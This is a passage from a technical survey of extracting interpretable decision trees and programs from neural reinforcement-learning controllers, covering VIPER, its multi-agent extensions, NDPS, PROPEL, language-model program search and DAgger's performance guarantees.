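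It is less clear how many control problems are like Pong. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues asked how common critical states are in standard control tasks, and why the unweighted trees were larger. A comparison on one game cannot settle either question, and later tests have not always found a gain from weighting. Li and colleagues applied VIPER's resampling to recorded data from three classic control tasks, with six tree sizes for each. It beat unweighted behaviour cloning in only three of the 18 cases. However, they trained the trees without on-policy data, so the experiment tested only the weighting, not the full VIPER loop.

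Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose actions are continuous forces at the joints. The tree had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, about 96% of the network's 4,189. This shows that a tree can imitate a fairly complex controller, although one this large is impractical to read. They report no DAgger tree for comparison, so we can't tell from this result how much the weights contributed.

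### Disagreement where little is at stake

Accepting disagreements that have little effect on reward makes sense when the tree will replace the network, but it can ruin a tree meant to explain the network. In the invented dataset, weighting lowered the tree's agreement with the network from 99.5% to 90.5%. Someone reading the weighted tree to find out when the network turns left would learn about ten of the 200 rows.

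The lane-keeping task shows a subtler version of this. In round 3 the car drifted through 89 states in which the network would have steered left. If each step in the lane earns a reward of 1 and there are no further gusts, going straight loses no reward in the first 88 of those states. This is because Q is calculated as if the network took over at the next step, when it could still bring the car back. Only in the last state, one centimetre from the edge, does going straight lose any reward. A tree that lets the car drift until then and only then corrects has zero loss and full return, but it is a very inaccurate description of a network that corrects at 10 cm.

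This also affects verification, because a property such as "the controller never lets the car drift more than half a metre" holds for that network and fails for the tree. Conversely, if the reward does not penalize some kind of unsafe behaviour, the states where it occurs may have small weights, and the tree can behave safely there while the network does not. The weights help more when the property concerns disasters that the reward penalizes, since the states involved get the largest weights, but even then they do not guarantee that the tree and the network agree.

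Li and colleagues tested Dpic on Pong and measured how far each tree's state distribution was from the network's, on a scale where 0 means identical. With tree size limited to 80, the distance was 0.34 for VIPER and 0.09 for Dpic. Most of VIPER's distance probably comes from training on the tree's own states rather than from the weights. Dpic trained only on states that the network visited, and a version of VIPER that did the same but kept the weights stayed about as close to the network as Dpic did, though it scored −7.6 instead of 21.

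A tree meant to copy a policy faithfully needs an objective that doesn't weight states by the cost of a mistake. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) extracts a tree with plain DAgger and uses it as the basis for verbal explanations of an agent's behaviour.

Anyone who uses VIPER to build a stand-in should at least measure agreement on the original rows, not the resampled ones. In the invented dataset, the tree that handles the critical rows scores 94% on the resampled rows, and the tree that misses them scores 67%. On the original rows, the tree that misses them scores higher.

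### Teams of trees

Weighting is harder with several agents, because how much one agent's mistake matters depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams in which each agent has its own network and gets its own tree. In one test task, two defenders guard two targets. An adversary tries to reach the real target but does not know which one it is, so the defenders must split up and cover both.

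IVIPER, the simplest multi-agent extension of VIPER, runs VIPER once per agent while networks control all the other agents. Each tree therefore learns to work with expert partners. If all the partners are small trees too, they make mistakes that did not occur in training. These mistakes recreate the mismatch between training and deployment that DAgger was meant to remove.

MAVIPER, the full method, changes the loop in three places. For the rollouts, it puts all the latest trees in control together, so the dataset contains the situations that the team of trees gets into. The weight for agent i becomes

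w_i(x) = E[Q_i(x, π*_i(x), a_others) − min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_others)],

where x is what all the agents observe, and the average runs over the possible actions of the others. A state counts as critical for an agent if a bad action there would hurt across the range of things its partners might do, and not only if they act like experts.

The third change is to the fitting, where MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before each split, it uses temporary trees to predict what every agent's finished tree would do in each row. It then drops the rows in which more than one agent would get its action wrong, because one agent's correct action may help little when its partners fail anyway, and the tree should not use a split on it.

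With trees at most four levels deep, MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets in about 77% of episodes, averaged over several kinds of opponent. IVIPER's defenders did so in 33%, and trees fitted only to recordings of the networks did so in 24%. Judging by the tests inside the trees, MAVIPER may have done better because its defenders tended to focus on one target each, while both IVIPER defenders mostly used the position of the real target. Removing either the new weights or the prediction step made the team perform worse.

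MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER comes mainly from better coordination. When only one defender used a tree and its partner kept its network, the two methods performed much more similarly. At depth six, the plain imitation tree collected the most reward in that setting, although Milani and colleagues note that a defender's reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays.

MAVIPER is slow because it grows the trees jointly. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, which handles coordination entirely through the state weights. It averages the Q-functions of the whole team and weights each state by the difference in this average between the networks' joint action and the worst joint action. All agents share one resampled dataset, and CART fits each tree separately. To save simulation time, HYDRAVIPER collects new episodes only to replace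 rows whose weight is close to zero, and during validation it gives more test episodes to the trees that look promising.

In a task where three agents must spread out over three targets, HYDRAVIPER took 206 seconds and MAVIPER took 21,189. Their penalties were nearly the same, at 144.5 and 144.4, while the networks' penalty was 122.7. On a simulated road in Ingolstadt with seven sets of traffic lights, HYDRAVIPER's trees kept the average queue at 19.8, compared with 23.0 for the networks and 24.3 for MAVIPER.

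Finding the worst joint action means trying all 1,944 combinations for the seven intersections. Splitting the intersections into two neighbouring groups cut this to 72 for the larger group and shortened the run by 20% without a loss in performance.

Chen and colleagues found that the team weights did better than IVIPER's individual weights. Their only unweighted trees also lacked on-policy data. Those trees did far worse, with average queues of 138 on a similar road in Cologne against 17 for HYDRAVIPER, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the querying.

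### Weights from other sources

Other recent methods also concentrate on important states but measure importance differently. For their power-grid tree, Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, a little below the level at which the controller starts to intervene. This fixed cut-off requires no Q-function, but someone has to know where the dangerous states are to set it.

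Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, extracted a policy that decides when an offshore wind farm should reduce its output to help balance the grid. The policy is a sum of simple curves instead of a tree. They weighted each recorded decision by how much more profit it earned than a simple price rule would have. Raw earnings would be a poor weight, since in some periods every controller loses money whatever it does. The extra profit is closer in spirit to V(s) − min_a Q(s, a) than raw earnings are.

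The weighted and unweighted policies both explained 57% of the variation in the network's actions, but weighting modestly reduced costs, from 0.63 to 0.58 euros per megawatt in each 15-minute period. A larger unweighted model of the same type had costs of 0.36 euros, so using a larger model reduced costs more than weighting did.

Researchers also disagree somewhat over whether a single tree is the right target. MoËT, developed by Vasic and colleagues, trains several trees for different regions of the state space. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a variant that uses one tree at a time beat VIPER on agreement and reward. Milani and colleagues found the difference between MoËT and VIPER too small to justify MoËT's more complicated policy.

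Continuous actions are a harder problem for VIPER's weights, because finding the minimum over actions means searching infinitely many of them. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) runs a DAgger loop for such problems without Q-values. It groups the visited states into clusters, picks clusters with equal probability, adds a little random noise to the chosen cluster's centre and queries the network there. Unlike VIPER's weights, this gives a rare situation as many rows as a common one, whether or not a mistake there would do much harm.

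## Extracting programs: NDPS, PROPEL and local search

VIPER and its multi-agent successors rely on CART, which grows a tree one test at a time. This works because a new test affects only the rows that reach it, so CART can immediately measure whether it separates them better. A program is harder to build this way. A single expression may affect the action in every state, and a half-written program produces no action, so it cannot be scored until it is complete. Programs are also discrete, with nothing halfway between one that adds two sensor readings and one that compares them, so a search cannot follow a gradient towards a better structure as neural network training does with weights.

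In 2018 Verma and colleagues introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which uses a trained network to guide the search for a program. Searching directly for the program with the highest return works poorly, because return can change erratically from one program to the next. Imitating the network is a simpler objective, because it compares the program's actions with the network's state by state instead of adding up reward over a long episode.

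### The sketch and one extracted program

The main test of NDPS was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The program receives recent readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. In its language, `peek` returns one past reading and `fold` combines several, for instance by adding them up. The full language allows too many programs to search, so the sketch, a grammar, restricts the search to PID controllers and if-then-else rules that switch between them.

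A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a standard engineering device for holding a measured quantity at a target. The error is the target minus the current reading. The controller's output is

c_1 · (current error) + c_2 · (sum of recent errors) + c_3 · (previous reading − current reading).

The first term corrects the present error, the second builds up if an error persists, and the third resists rapid change. In TORCS, the sum covers the last five readings. The sketch fixes this form, and NDPS must find the coefficients, the sensors to use and the conditions for switching.

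For the Aalborg track, NDPS found this acceleration program, condensed here because the original writes the formula out twice:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001: target = 0.44
else: target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of target - rpm over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, the car's position across the track and the engine speed, `rpm`. It aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is in the middle of the track. Suppose the engine speed has held at 0.40 for five readings. If the car is in the middle, the error is 0.04 and the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.161, a light press on the accelerator. Anywhere else, the error and the output are both 0.

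The last term has the strongest effect. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40 with the car in the middle, this term contributes 48.79 × (−0.01), or about −0.49, and the total falls to −0.33. The program therefore stops accelerating as soon as the engine speed rises quickly, even though the speed is still below its target.

Swapping the two readings in the last line of this program changes the output in the same situation from −0.33 to 0.65, so the car accelerates hardest when the engine speed is already rising. This small edit changes the action in every state where the engine speed is not constant, whereas moving a threshold in a decision tree affects only the states between the old threshold and the new one.

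### How NDPS searches

```
1  H = states from one lap driven by the network,
       each with the network's action
2  e = the program with the highest return among several
       that imitate the network closely on H
3  repeat:
4      drive one lap with e; add the states it visits to H,
           each with the network's action
5      list templates that resemble e and obey the sketch
6      fit the numbers in each template to H
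7      e = the fitted program closest to the network on H
8  until the return stops improving
9  return the program from before the last change
```

Line 4 is on-policy querying, which Verma and colleagues call input augmentation. It matches DAgger with the simplest mixing schedule, which VIPER also uses.

Lines 5 to 7 do the job that CART does for trees. A template is a program with blanks in place of its constants. To make one, NDPS blanks out the constants in the current program, deletes some of its expressions and regrows them from the sketch, trying shorter expressions first. For instance, it might delete the acceleration program's condition on track position and grow a test on another sensor in its place.

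It then fills in the blanks so as to minimise

Σ_{h∈H} ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖,

where e(h) is the program's action after the sensor history h and e_N(h) is the network's. Acceleration and steering are continuous, so the program can be nearly right, and a distance is more useful than a count of disagreements. The fitting method is Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on the numbers tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones to try.

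The fitting method can matter a great deal. For three classic control tasks with only two or three possible actions, Verma and colleagues also used a constraint solver, which searches for numbers that make the program match the network's action in as many recorded cases as possible. On cart-pole, the solver's program had a return of 183.15 and the one fitted by Bayesian optimization 143.21, against 197.53 for the network. The solver did not scale to the continuous actions of TORCS.

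NDPS uses return more than plain DAgger does. It uses return to choose the program the search starts from, and Verma and colleagues found the results quite sensitive to that choice. It also uses return to decide when to stop searching, so a program that agrees better with the network but drives worse does not become the final result.

### Two tracks, with and without querying

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and gave each version twelve hours to produce a program that could finish the race. The lap times are averages over three laps, in minutes and seconds as in the paper.

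| | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Full NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| No if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No network to imitate | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| No input augmentation | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| No sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

Without input augmentation, the search has data only from the lap that the network drove. No program fitted to that lap could complete a lap on either track. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the lack of guidance once the program strays even slightly from the network's path. Some straying is inevitable, because a few PID controllers cannot reproduce the network's driving exactly.

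On CG-Speedway-1, the version without a network did better than the version that had one but never queried it on the program's own laps. Imitating one recorded lap apparently worked less well than using the reward alone. On Aalborg, the harder track, neither version produced a program that could finish.

This is strong evidence that querying was necessary here, but it doesn't show how much querying helped, since a search that runs out of time may have been close to success or far from it. The evidence also comes from few runs, and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 results rest on three models.

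The if-then-else rules made little difference. Removing them made the car 0.04 seconds slower on one track and about six seconds slower on the other. On Aalborg, this may be because the acceleration program's higher target applies only in a very narrow band around the middle of the track, where the car probably spends little time. The steering program for Aalborg has no conditions.

Even the full method drove more slowly than the network, by 13% on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% on Aalborg. The difference may come partly from the search, but the language also limits what any program can do. More queries cannot fix a student's inability to express its teacher's policy, which Rajabpour and colleagues call the representation gap.

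### PROPEL and a network that stays close to the program

NDPS and VIPER both query a network that never changes. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the network and the program in alternation. Their method, PROPEL, works with a mixed policy,

h(s) = π(s) + λ · f(s),

where π is the current program, f is a neural network and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the network's contribution small. Each cycle has two steps.

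In the update step, the program stays fixed and reinforcement learning trains f to raise the return of the mixed policy, so the network learns a correction to the program rather than a complete driving policy. In the projection step, a DAgger loop fits a new program using the mixed policy as its oracle, and this program becomes π for the next cycle.

Suppose the current program always sets the acceleration to 0.4. The update step improves the driving by adding about 0.1 on straights and subtracting about 0.1 in bends, along with tiny adjustments for each metre of track. The projection reduces this to a single rule, "0.3 in a bend, otherwise 0.5", and loses the tiny adjustments. The next update starts from the improved program.

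Because the oracle is now a small correction to an existing program, it is less likely to behave in ways that no program can express. The stored actions go out of date as the oracle changes, but the stored states remain useful. PROPEL can query the current mixed policy again in the states from earlier laps, which takes far less work than driving new laps. Verma and colleagues prove a regret bound for the alternation, under assumptions that include a convex cost.

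### Five tracks and the failures of the oracle

The experiments covered five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds each. PROPEL extracted either programs built from PID controllers, as NDPS does, or regression trees, which output numbers instead of discrete actions. Both versions started from a simple hand-written PID controller. The table gives the median best lap time in seconds across seeds, with the share of seeds that crashed in brackets. There is no median time where more than half the seeds crashed.

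| Track | Hand-written start | Network | NDPS | VIPER | PROPEL, programs | PROPEL, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 312.92 (0%) | 78.82 (24%) | 108.25 (24%) | 83.60 (24%) | 93.67 (4%) | 78.33 (4%) |
| E-Road | 322.59 (0%) | 89.71 (28%) | 126.80 (28%) | 87.53 (28%) | 119.17 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244.19 (0%) | 101.06 (40%) | 163.25 (40%) | 110.57 (40%) | 147.28 (12%) | 109.83 (16%) |
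| Ruudskogen | 340.29 (0%) | none (68%) | none (68%) | none (68%) | 124.58 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | 402.89 (0%) | none (92%) | none (92%) | none (92%) | 256.59 (16%) | 236.01 (36%) |

On every track, NDPS and VIPER crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the network they imitated, including 23 of 25 runs on Alpine-2. The same seeds probably failed each time, with networks that could not finish a lap producing programs and trees that could not finish either. A method that queries a fixed oracle inherits the oracle's failures, because copying the oracle's action does not help in a state that the oracle itself cannot drive out of.

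PROPEL's programs crashed in only four of the 25 runs on each of the two hardest tracks. The alternation may not be the only reason, because PROPEL also had a different starting point, a slow controller that never crashed. In an appendix, Verma and colleagues report that when PROPEL started from the trained network instead, its policies crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, the same shares as the network. On Aalborg, the programs crashed in 48% of runs and the trees in 56%, slightly more often than the network.

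The safe start was thus essential on the hardest tracks but not sufficient, since the hand-written controller took 340 seconds to lap Ruudskogen and PROPEL's programs took 125. The alternation could also repair some of the network's failures when they were less frequent. On E-Road, the network crashed in 28% of runs, while the programs that started from it crashed in 8%.

Such failures are common. When Rajabpour and colleagues trained 15 networks on Aalborg with a reward that encouraged slower driving, only four learned to complete the track.

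Imitating a fixed oracle can also produce a poor policy when the oracle itself performs well. On a pendulum task, where scores closer to zero are better, the oracle network scored −132.70. NDPS scored −435.71 and VIPER −394.11, while PROPEL scored −187.71 with programs and −139.09 with trees. The hand-written starting policy scored only −875.53, so it is unlikely to explain PROPEL's lead. The lead probably comes from keeping the oracle close enough for the program or tree to imitate.

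PROPEL is only suitable for producing a policy that will replace the network. Its final program is of little help to an engineer who wants to understand or verify a network already in use, because the program imitates a mixed policy that developed alongside it.

### Local search on a pendulum

PROPEL's projection step can use any method that fits a program to labelled states. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) proposes one that needs no sketch of PID controllers. It uses types, which specify the kind of value each operation takes and returns, so the search skips programs that combine operations in impossible ways. For example, "greater than" takes two numbers and returns true or false, so it can be the condition of an if-then-else, but "add" cannot because it returns a number.

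For each part of the current program, a search step tries every correctly typed replacement up to a fixed nesting depth, then keeps the program that best matches the oracle's recorded actions. The replacement may contain the part it replaces, so the search can extend an expression without rediscovering it. The depth limit keeps the number of evaluations manageable. In a test on randomly generated programs, one step at depth five required about as many evaluations as 20 steps at depth four. Repeated shallow steps can therefore build long programs that a single deep search could not reach.

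The search runs inside a DAgger loop. The oracle controls the system for five episodes at the start, and the latest program controls it for two more in each later round. One variant reduces computation by keeping only the oracle's own episodes and the newest batch, but it loses the protection against forgetting that keeping all the rows provides.

The test task was to swing a pendulum from a hanging position up to vertical and balance it there. The oracle was a network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons. After four rounds, the search had found a program that could do both:

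```
torque = x1 * cos(exp(sign(x3 - 1 + exp(x2)^2)))
```

The formula is short but takes some work to interpret. The `sign` function returns 1 or −1, and the two functions around it turn these values into −0.91 and 0.93, so the program switches between two multiples of `x1`. The paper defines `x1` as the sine of the pendulum's angle and `x2` as the cosine, but its hand-written controller for the same task makes sense only if the two are swapped. If they are, then near the vertical `x1` is close to 1 and the expression inside `sign` is roughly the angular velocity plus twice the angle. The program therefore pushes at almost full strength against the direction in which the pendulum is leaning or falling.

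By round 56, the search had produced a program of 121 tokens (operations and their inputs). It resembled the network more closely than the round-four program did, but it performed only slightly better and was much harder to read. The round-four program is clearly the better choice for replacing the network, though the longer one may be preferable for someone who needs a close approximation of it.

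The paper also warns that on-policy querying does not always clearly help, because a suboptimal oracle may make mistakes in states it rarely visits. This concern applies even to a network that performs well when it is in control, unlike the one in TORCS, which often failed on its own laps.

### Programs written by language models

Large language models offer another way to search for programs. A model trained on a lot of code can propose a plausible controller from a task description, which reduces the need for a sketch or for enumerating neighbours. A direct successor to NDPS would have a language model write the program, run it, and query a neural oracle for an action in each state the program reaches. The 2025 and 2026 systems described here come close in several ways, but none does all three.

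Most of them drop the oracle and use only the return. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) have a language model revise a simple starting program for each of 27 control tasks. They run each candidate in the simulator and keep it if its average score improves. With the best of ten language models, the final programs had an average normalised score of 0.728, compared with 0.204 for the starting programs and 0.656 for networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the lead over PPO came from tasks with discrete actions; on the 16 continuous tasks, the programs scored 0.633 and the networks 0.603. The networks were trained with one seed and for at most a million steps per task, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

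*Code to Control* (2026) similarly gives a language model the observations, actions and rewards from an episode, and the coding agents in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) work out how actions lead to rewards before they write a policy. If methods like these keep improving, anyone who only needs a good readable controller may not have to train a network first. Another reason to skip the network, given in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), is that programs that mimic a network tend not to generalise beyond the situations the network can handle. But a program written only to achieve high return can't be used to understand how a particular network behaves.

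Numerical constants are a weak point of these searches, as they were for NDPS. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) criticises earlier methods for leaving the language model to guess suitable constants, and adds a numerical search for them. This returns to the approach in NDPS, where one procedure proposes the program's structure and another fits the constants.

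In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the program's own rollouts to find where it goes wrong. For a car-racing task, a language model writes the structure of the policy, and imitation learning fits its numerical parameters to one human demonstration. The policy then drives, and the language model writes small tests to run on the recorded drive. In one test, the car steered back towards the centre in only 14.9% of the steps it spent off the track, so the language model added a rule for stronger steering there. After several such revisions, the average return rose from 766.5 to 882.0, about the same as the human's 871.0.

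This corrects the kind of fault DAgger was designed for, without new labels. The language model's general idea of driving determines what the car should do off the track, while the program's numerical parameters are always fitted to the same demonstration. That idea can be wrong about a particular driver. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the language model assumes that steering should counteract a spin, but an expert may steer into the rotation in a sharp turn. Querying the driver would show what that driver does, and querying a neural oracle instead of a person would take almost no effort.

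In other work, the learner does aim to copy an existing policy but cannot query it freely. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), language models try to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour. The models cannot place a hidden program in a state of their choice, but they can write opponents that steer a game towards situations where the program's next move would be informative. The best model closed 72% of the initial distance between its program's actions and the hidden program's, and the weakest closed 34%.

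Rahmani and colleagues compared this probing with passive observation for four of the models on five games. Probing helped in 16 of the 20 model-game combinations, though often only a little. The average remaining distance fell from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5, but barely improved for the other two models. The passive versions also received fresh games in every round, which probably made the difference smaller. The benchmark scores each reconstruction in states that the hidden program reaches, so the results are relevant to building a stand-in for that program, but not to how well the reconstruction would play by itself.

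At the other extreme, the learner has only a fixed record. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to compile a teacher's recorded traces into a program that guides smaller models. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), Wang, Bulitko and colleagues also work from recorded behaviour, in their case that of neural networks controlling simulated animals that search for grass. They train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on randomly generated formulas and the actions they produce. Given a set of an animal's observations and actions, the transformer writes a short formula that reproduces the actions, such as "move to the neighbouring cell with the most grass".

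On average, these formulas matched the animals' networks better than formulas from a genetic algorithm did, and the transformer produced them much faster. Wang and colleagues assume that the network is unavailable, so their method is a form of behaviour cloning. If the network is available, the same transformer could probably replace the slow search inside a DAgger loop, since each round would need only one more pass over a larger set of labelled states.

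## What the performance guarantees cover for trees and programs

VIPER, NDPS and PROPEL all contain a DAgger loop. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published this loop with a proof that it finds a policy nearly as good as the oracle. Part of the proof relates disagreements with the oracle to lost return, and this part holds for any tree or program. The rest shows that few disagreements remain after many rounds, but only if the fitting method has properties that CART lacks.

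### From disagreements to lost return

For a finished tree π, ε is the share of the states π reaches in which it disagrees with the oracle. In the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning, ε is instead measured over the states the oracle reaches. As before, J is the expected total cost of an episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step.

Ross and colleagues hand control from the tree to the oracle one step later at a time. Let π_{1:t} be the policy in which the tree chooses the first t actions and the oracle chooses the rest. Then π_{1:0} is the oracle, π_{1:T} is the tree, and

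J(π) − J(π*) = [J(π_{1:1}) − J(π_{1:0})] + [J(π_{1:2}) − J(π_{1:1})] + … + [J(π_{1:T}) − J(π_{1:T−1})],

because everything between the first and last policy cancels. The two policies in the t-th bracket act identically for t − 1 steps, so they arrive in the same states with the same probabilities. At step t, the tree acts in one case and the oracle in the other. After that, the oracle is in control in both.

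If the tree and the oracle choose the same action at step t, the bracket gains nothing. If they choose different actions, the extra cost is at most u, the largest amount that one wrong action can add when the oracle makes every later choice. With ε_t as the probability of a disagreement at step t, each bracket is at most uε_t. The sum is at most u(ε_1 + … + ε_T), which gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

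If the oracle can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

u only has to cover states that the tree reaches, so it depends on the tree as well as the oracle. In the lane-keeping task, suppose every step after the car leaves the lane carries a penalty of 1. If a tree never lets the car drift more than half a metre, no single wrong action can take the car out of the lane, and u is 0. If a tree lets the car drift to the edge of the lane, one wrong action there can lead to penalties for nearly the whole episode, and u is close to 200.

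### No-regret learning and the class error

The inequality is useful only if ε is small on the states the tree itself visits, and fitting does not directly ensure this. CART fits each new tree to states that earlier trees visited, but the new tree may visit different ones.

Ross and colleagues treat this as a problem in online learning, where a learner makes a choice in every round before it knows how that round will score it. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i. It then receives a loss function ℓ_i, where ℓ_i(π) is the disagreement rate of any policy π on the states that π_i reaches. The learner's average regret is the difference between its own average loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

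(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) ≤ γ_N.

A method is no-regret if γ_N goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows. The second term on the left is the class error ε_N, which is the average loss, over all the states gathered during the loop, of the best single policy in the allowed class.

In the first term, each policy's loss is its disagreement rate on its own states, which is exactly the ε that the inequality needs. The average of these rates is at most ε_N + γ_N, and at least one policy must be at or below the average. For that policy, once N is large enough,

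J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T.

DAgger qualifies because refitting on all the data is follow-the-leader, an online method that always uses the policy that would have done best so far. Follow-the-leader is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl around its minimum. A new batch of data then shifts the minimum only slightly, so the policy stabilizes.

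With T = 200, u = 5 and ε_N = 0.03, DAgger's bound allows the tree to lose up to 200 × 5 × 0.03 = 30 points, plus the constant. A tree extracted from a perfect 200-point controller would therefore still collect at least about 170. With the same error rate on the oracle's states, the cloning bound allows a loss of 200² × 0.03 = 1,200 points, which guarantees nothing because an episode yields at most 200. Reducing the 30 points in DAgger's bound to 2 would require an ε_N of 0.002.

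The theorem applies to some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last one, which is another reason to choose by validation. With unlimited episodes per round, the number of rounds N must be of order uT, or about 1,000 in this example. With only a few episodes per round, Ross and colleagues prove the result for N of order u²T², which is a million before constants, although they expect that a finer analysis would need fewer. Their Mario experiment succeeded with 20 rounds, and VIPER produced a perfect Pong tree in 80, both far fewer than the theorem requires.

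### How u enters Q-DAgger's bound

For Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, some policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_N + Õ(1),

where Õ(1) also hides logarithmic factors. There is no u in this bound because ε_N has a different meaning. It is now the average weighted loss, in which a disagreement in state s counts as w(s), the cost of the worst action there, instead of 1. Since w(s) is never larger than u, the weighted class error is at most u times the unweighted one, for the same policies and states. The two bounds coincide only if every disagreement happens where a mistake costs the most.

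Suppose the best tree disagrees with the network in 3% of the gathered states. In 0.01% of all gathered states, the tree is wrong in a critical state, where a mistake costs 200. In the other 2.99%, the worst action costs 0.1. DAgger's bound uses the largest cost for every disagreement, which gives 200 × 200 × 0.03 = 1,200. The weighted loss is 0.0299 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 200, or about 0.023, so Q-DAgger's bound is about 200 × 0.023 = 4.6. If the tree were wrong in critical states ten times as often, with the same 3% of disagreements, Q-DAgger's bound would rise to about 41.

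The loop must also run longer when the worst mistake is more severe. The theorem requires on the order of ℓ_max²T² rounds, where ℓ_max is the largest possible weighted loss. With ℓ_max = 200 and T = 200, that is 1.6 billion rounds, again ignoring constants. For a task with very critical states, the bound can therefore be informative but require more rounds than any feasible run could complete.

### PROPEL's bound and convex cost

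PROPEL alternates between improving a mixed policy and projecting it back onto a program, so its guarantee has a different form. Let K be the number of cycles and π_k the program after cycle k. Verma and colleagues prove that the expected value of

(1/K) Σ J(π_k) − J(best program in the class)

is of order σ√(1/K + ε_P) + β. Here σ measures the noise in the estimated gradient that guides the network's training, β is the systematic error in that estimate, and ε_P is the error of the projection, which arises when the search misses the program closest to the mixed policy.

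The bound is relative to the best program rather than a neural oracle, so a restrictive language does not add a class error to it. Projection errors do not accumulate across cycles, but they limit how small the bound can get. If ε_P is 0.04, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.22 after 100 cycles and never falls below 0.2.

The proof assumes that J is convex in policy space, meaning that a policy that averages the actions of two others has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. Many control tasks violate this assumption. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a policy that averages their steering drives straight into the obstacle.

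The set of programs must also be convex. Verma and colleagues note that random mixtures of programs would satisfy this condition, but PROPEL returns a single program. A second theorem covers finite data, with DAgger as the projection method. It also assumes that programs are differentiable in their parameters and that the controller explores by picking uniformly from a finite set of actions. However, an if-then-else rule that switches at a threshold is not differentiable, and acceleration and steering in TORCS are continuous. The theorems therefore do not cover PROPEL's good experimental results on the race tracks.

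### Where the argument fails for CART

VIPER has the same kind of gap, because a tree's loss is not convex. Bastani and colleagues conclude that no online learning algorithm for trees has the guarantees that DAgger needs, and they base their use of CART on follow-the-leader.

CART does not follow the leader, because its greedy search can miss the best tree for the data. But even a perfect search would not guarantee a policy that agrees with the network. Suppose a car is on a wide road and the only allowed policies are "always left" and "always right". Under "always left", the car spends almost the whole episode left of the centre, where the network steers right. Refitting on those states therefore selects "always right", which takes the car to the other side and disagrees with the network there.

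If every round adds the same number of rows and ties are broken in favor of "always left", the two policies alternate forever. Each one matches about half of the accumulated rows, so ε_N is about 0.5. But each policy is wrong in nearly every state it reaches, so the average regret stays near 0.5 however many rounds there are, and no policy in the sequence has an error rate close to ε_N on its own states.

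A controller that chooses between the two policies with equal probability at every step would disagree with the network only half the time. This random mixing is the usual way to restore convexity, but the result is no longer a single tree, as with SMILe.

The inequality J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε still holds for a CART tree because its derivation does not depend on how π was fitted. An engineer can estimate ε by running the finished tree in the simulator and querying the network at the states the tree visits. However, the same runs also provide an estimate of the tree's return, so the bound adds little. Ross and colleagues developed their theory for problems in which the learner may never observe the true cost. In policy extraction the reward is normally available, so the theorems are more useful for explaining why the loop tends to work than for calculating performance bounds.

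More rounds also cannot make up for a class that is too small. A tree with one test has two leaves, so it can output at most two actions. If the lane-keeping network uses each of its three actions in at least 5% of the gathered states, every such tree is wrong in at least 5% of them. With T = 200 and u = 5, the bound is then at least 50. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* makes the general point that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce this kind of error.

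### Cloning when the class contains the oracle

The theory changes considerably under realizability, the assumption that the allowed class contains a policy identical to the oracle. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether on-policy querying still has an advantage in that case. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, where a policy assigns a probability to each action and its loss is log(1/π(a|s)) for a recorded action a in state s. The loss is small if the policy gave the recorded action a high probability and very large if it gave that action a probability near zero.

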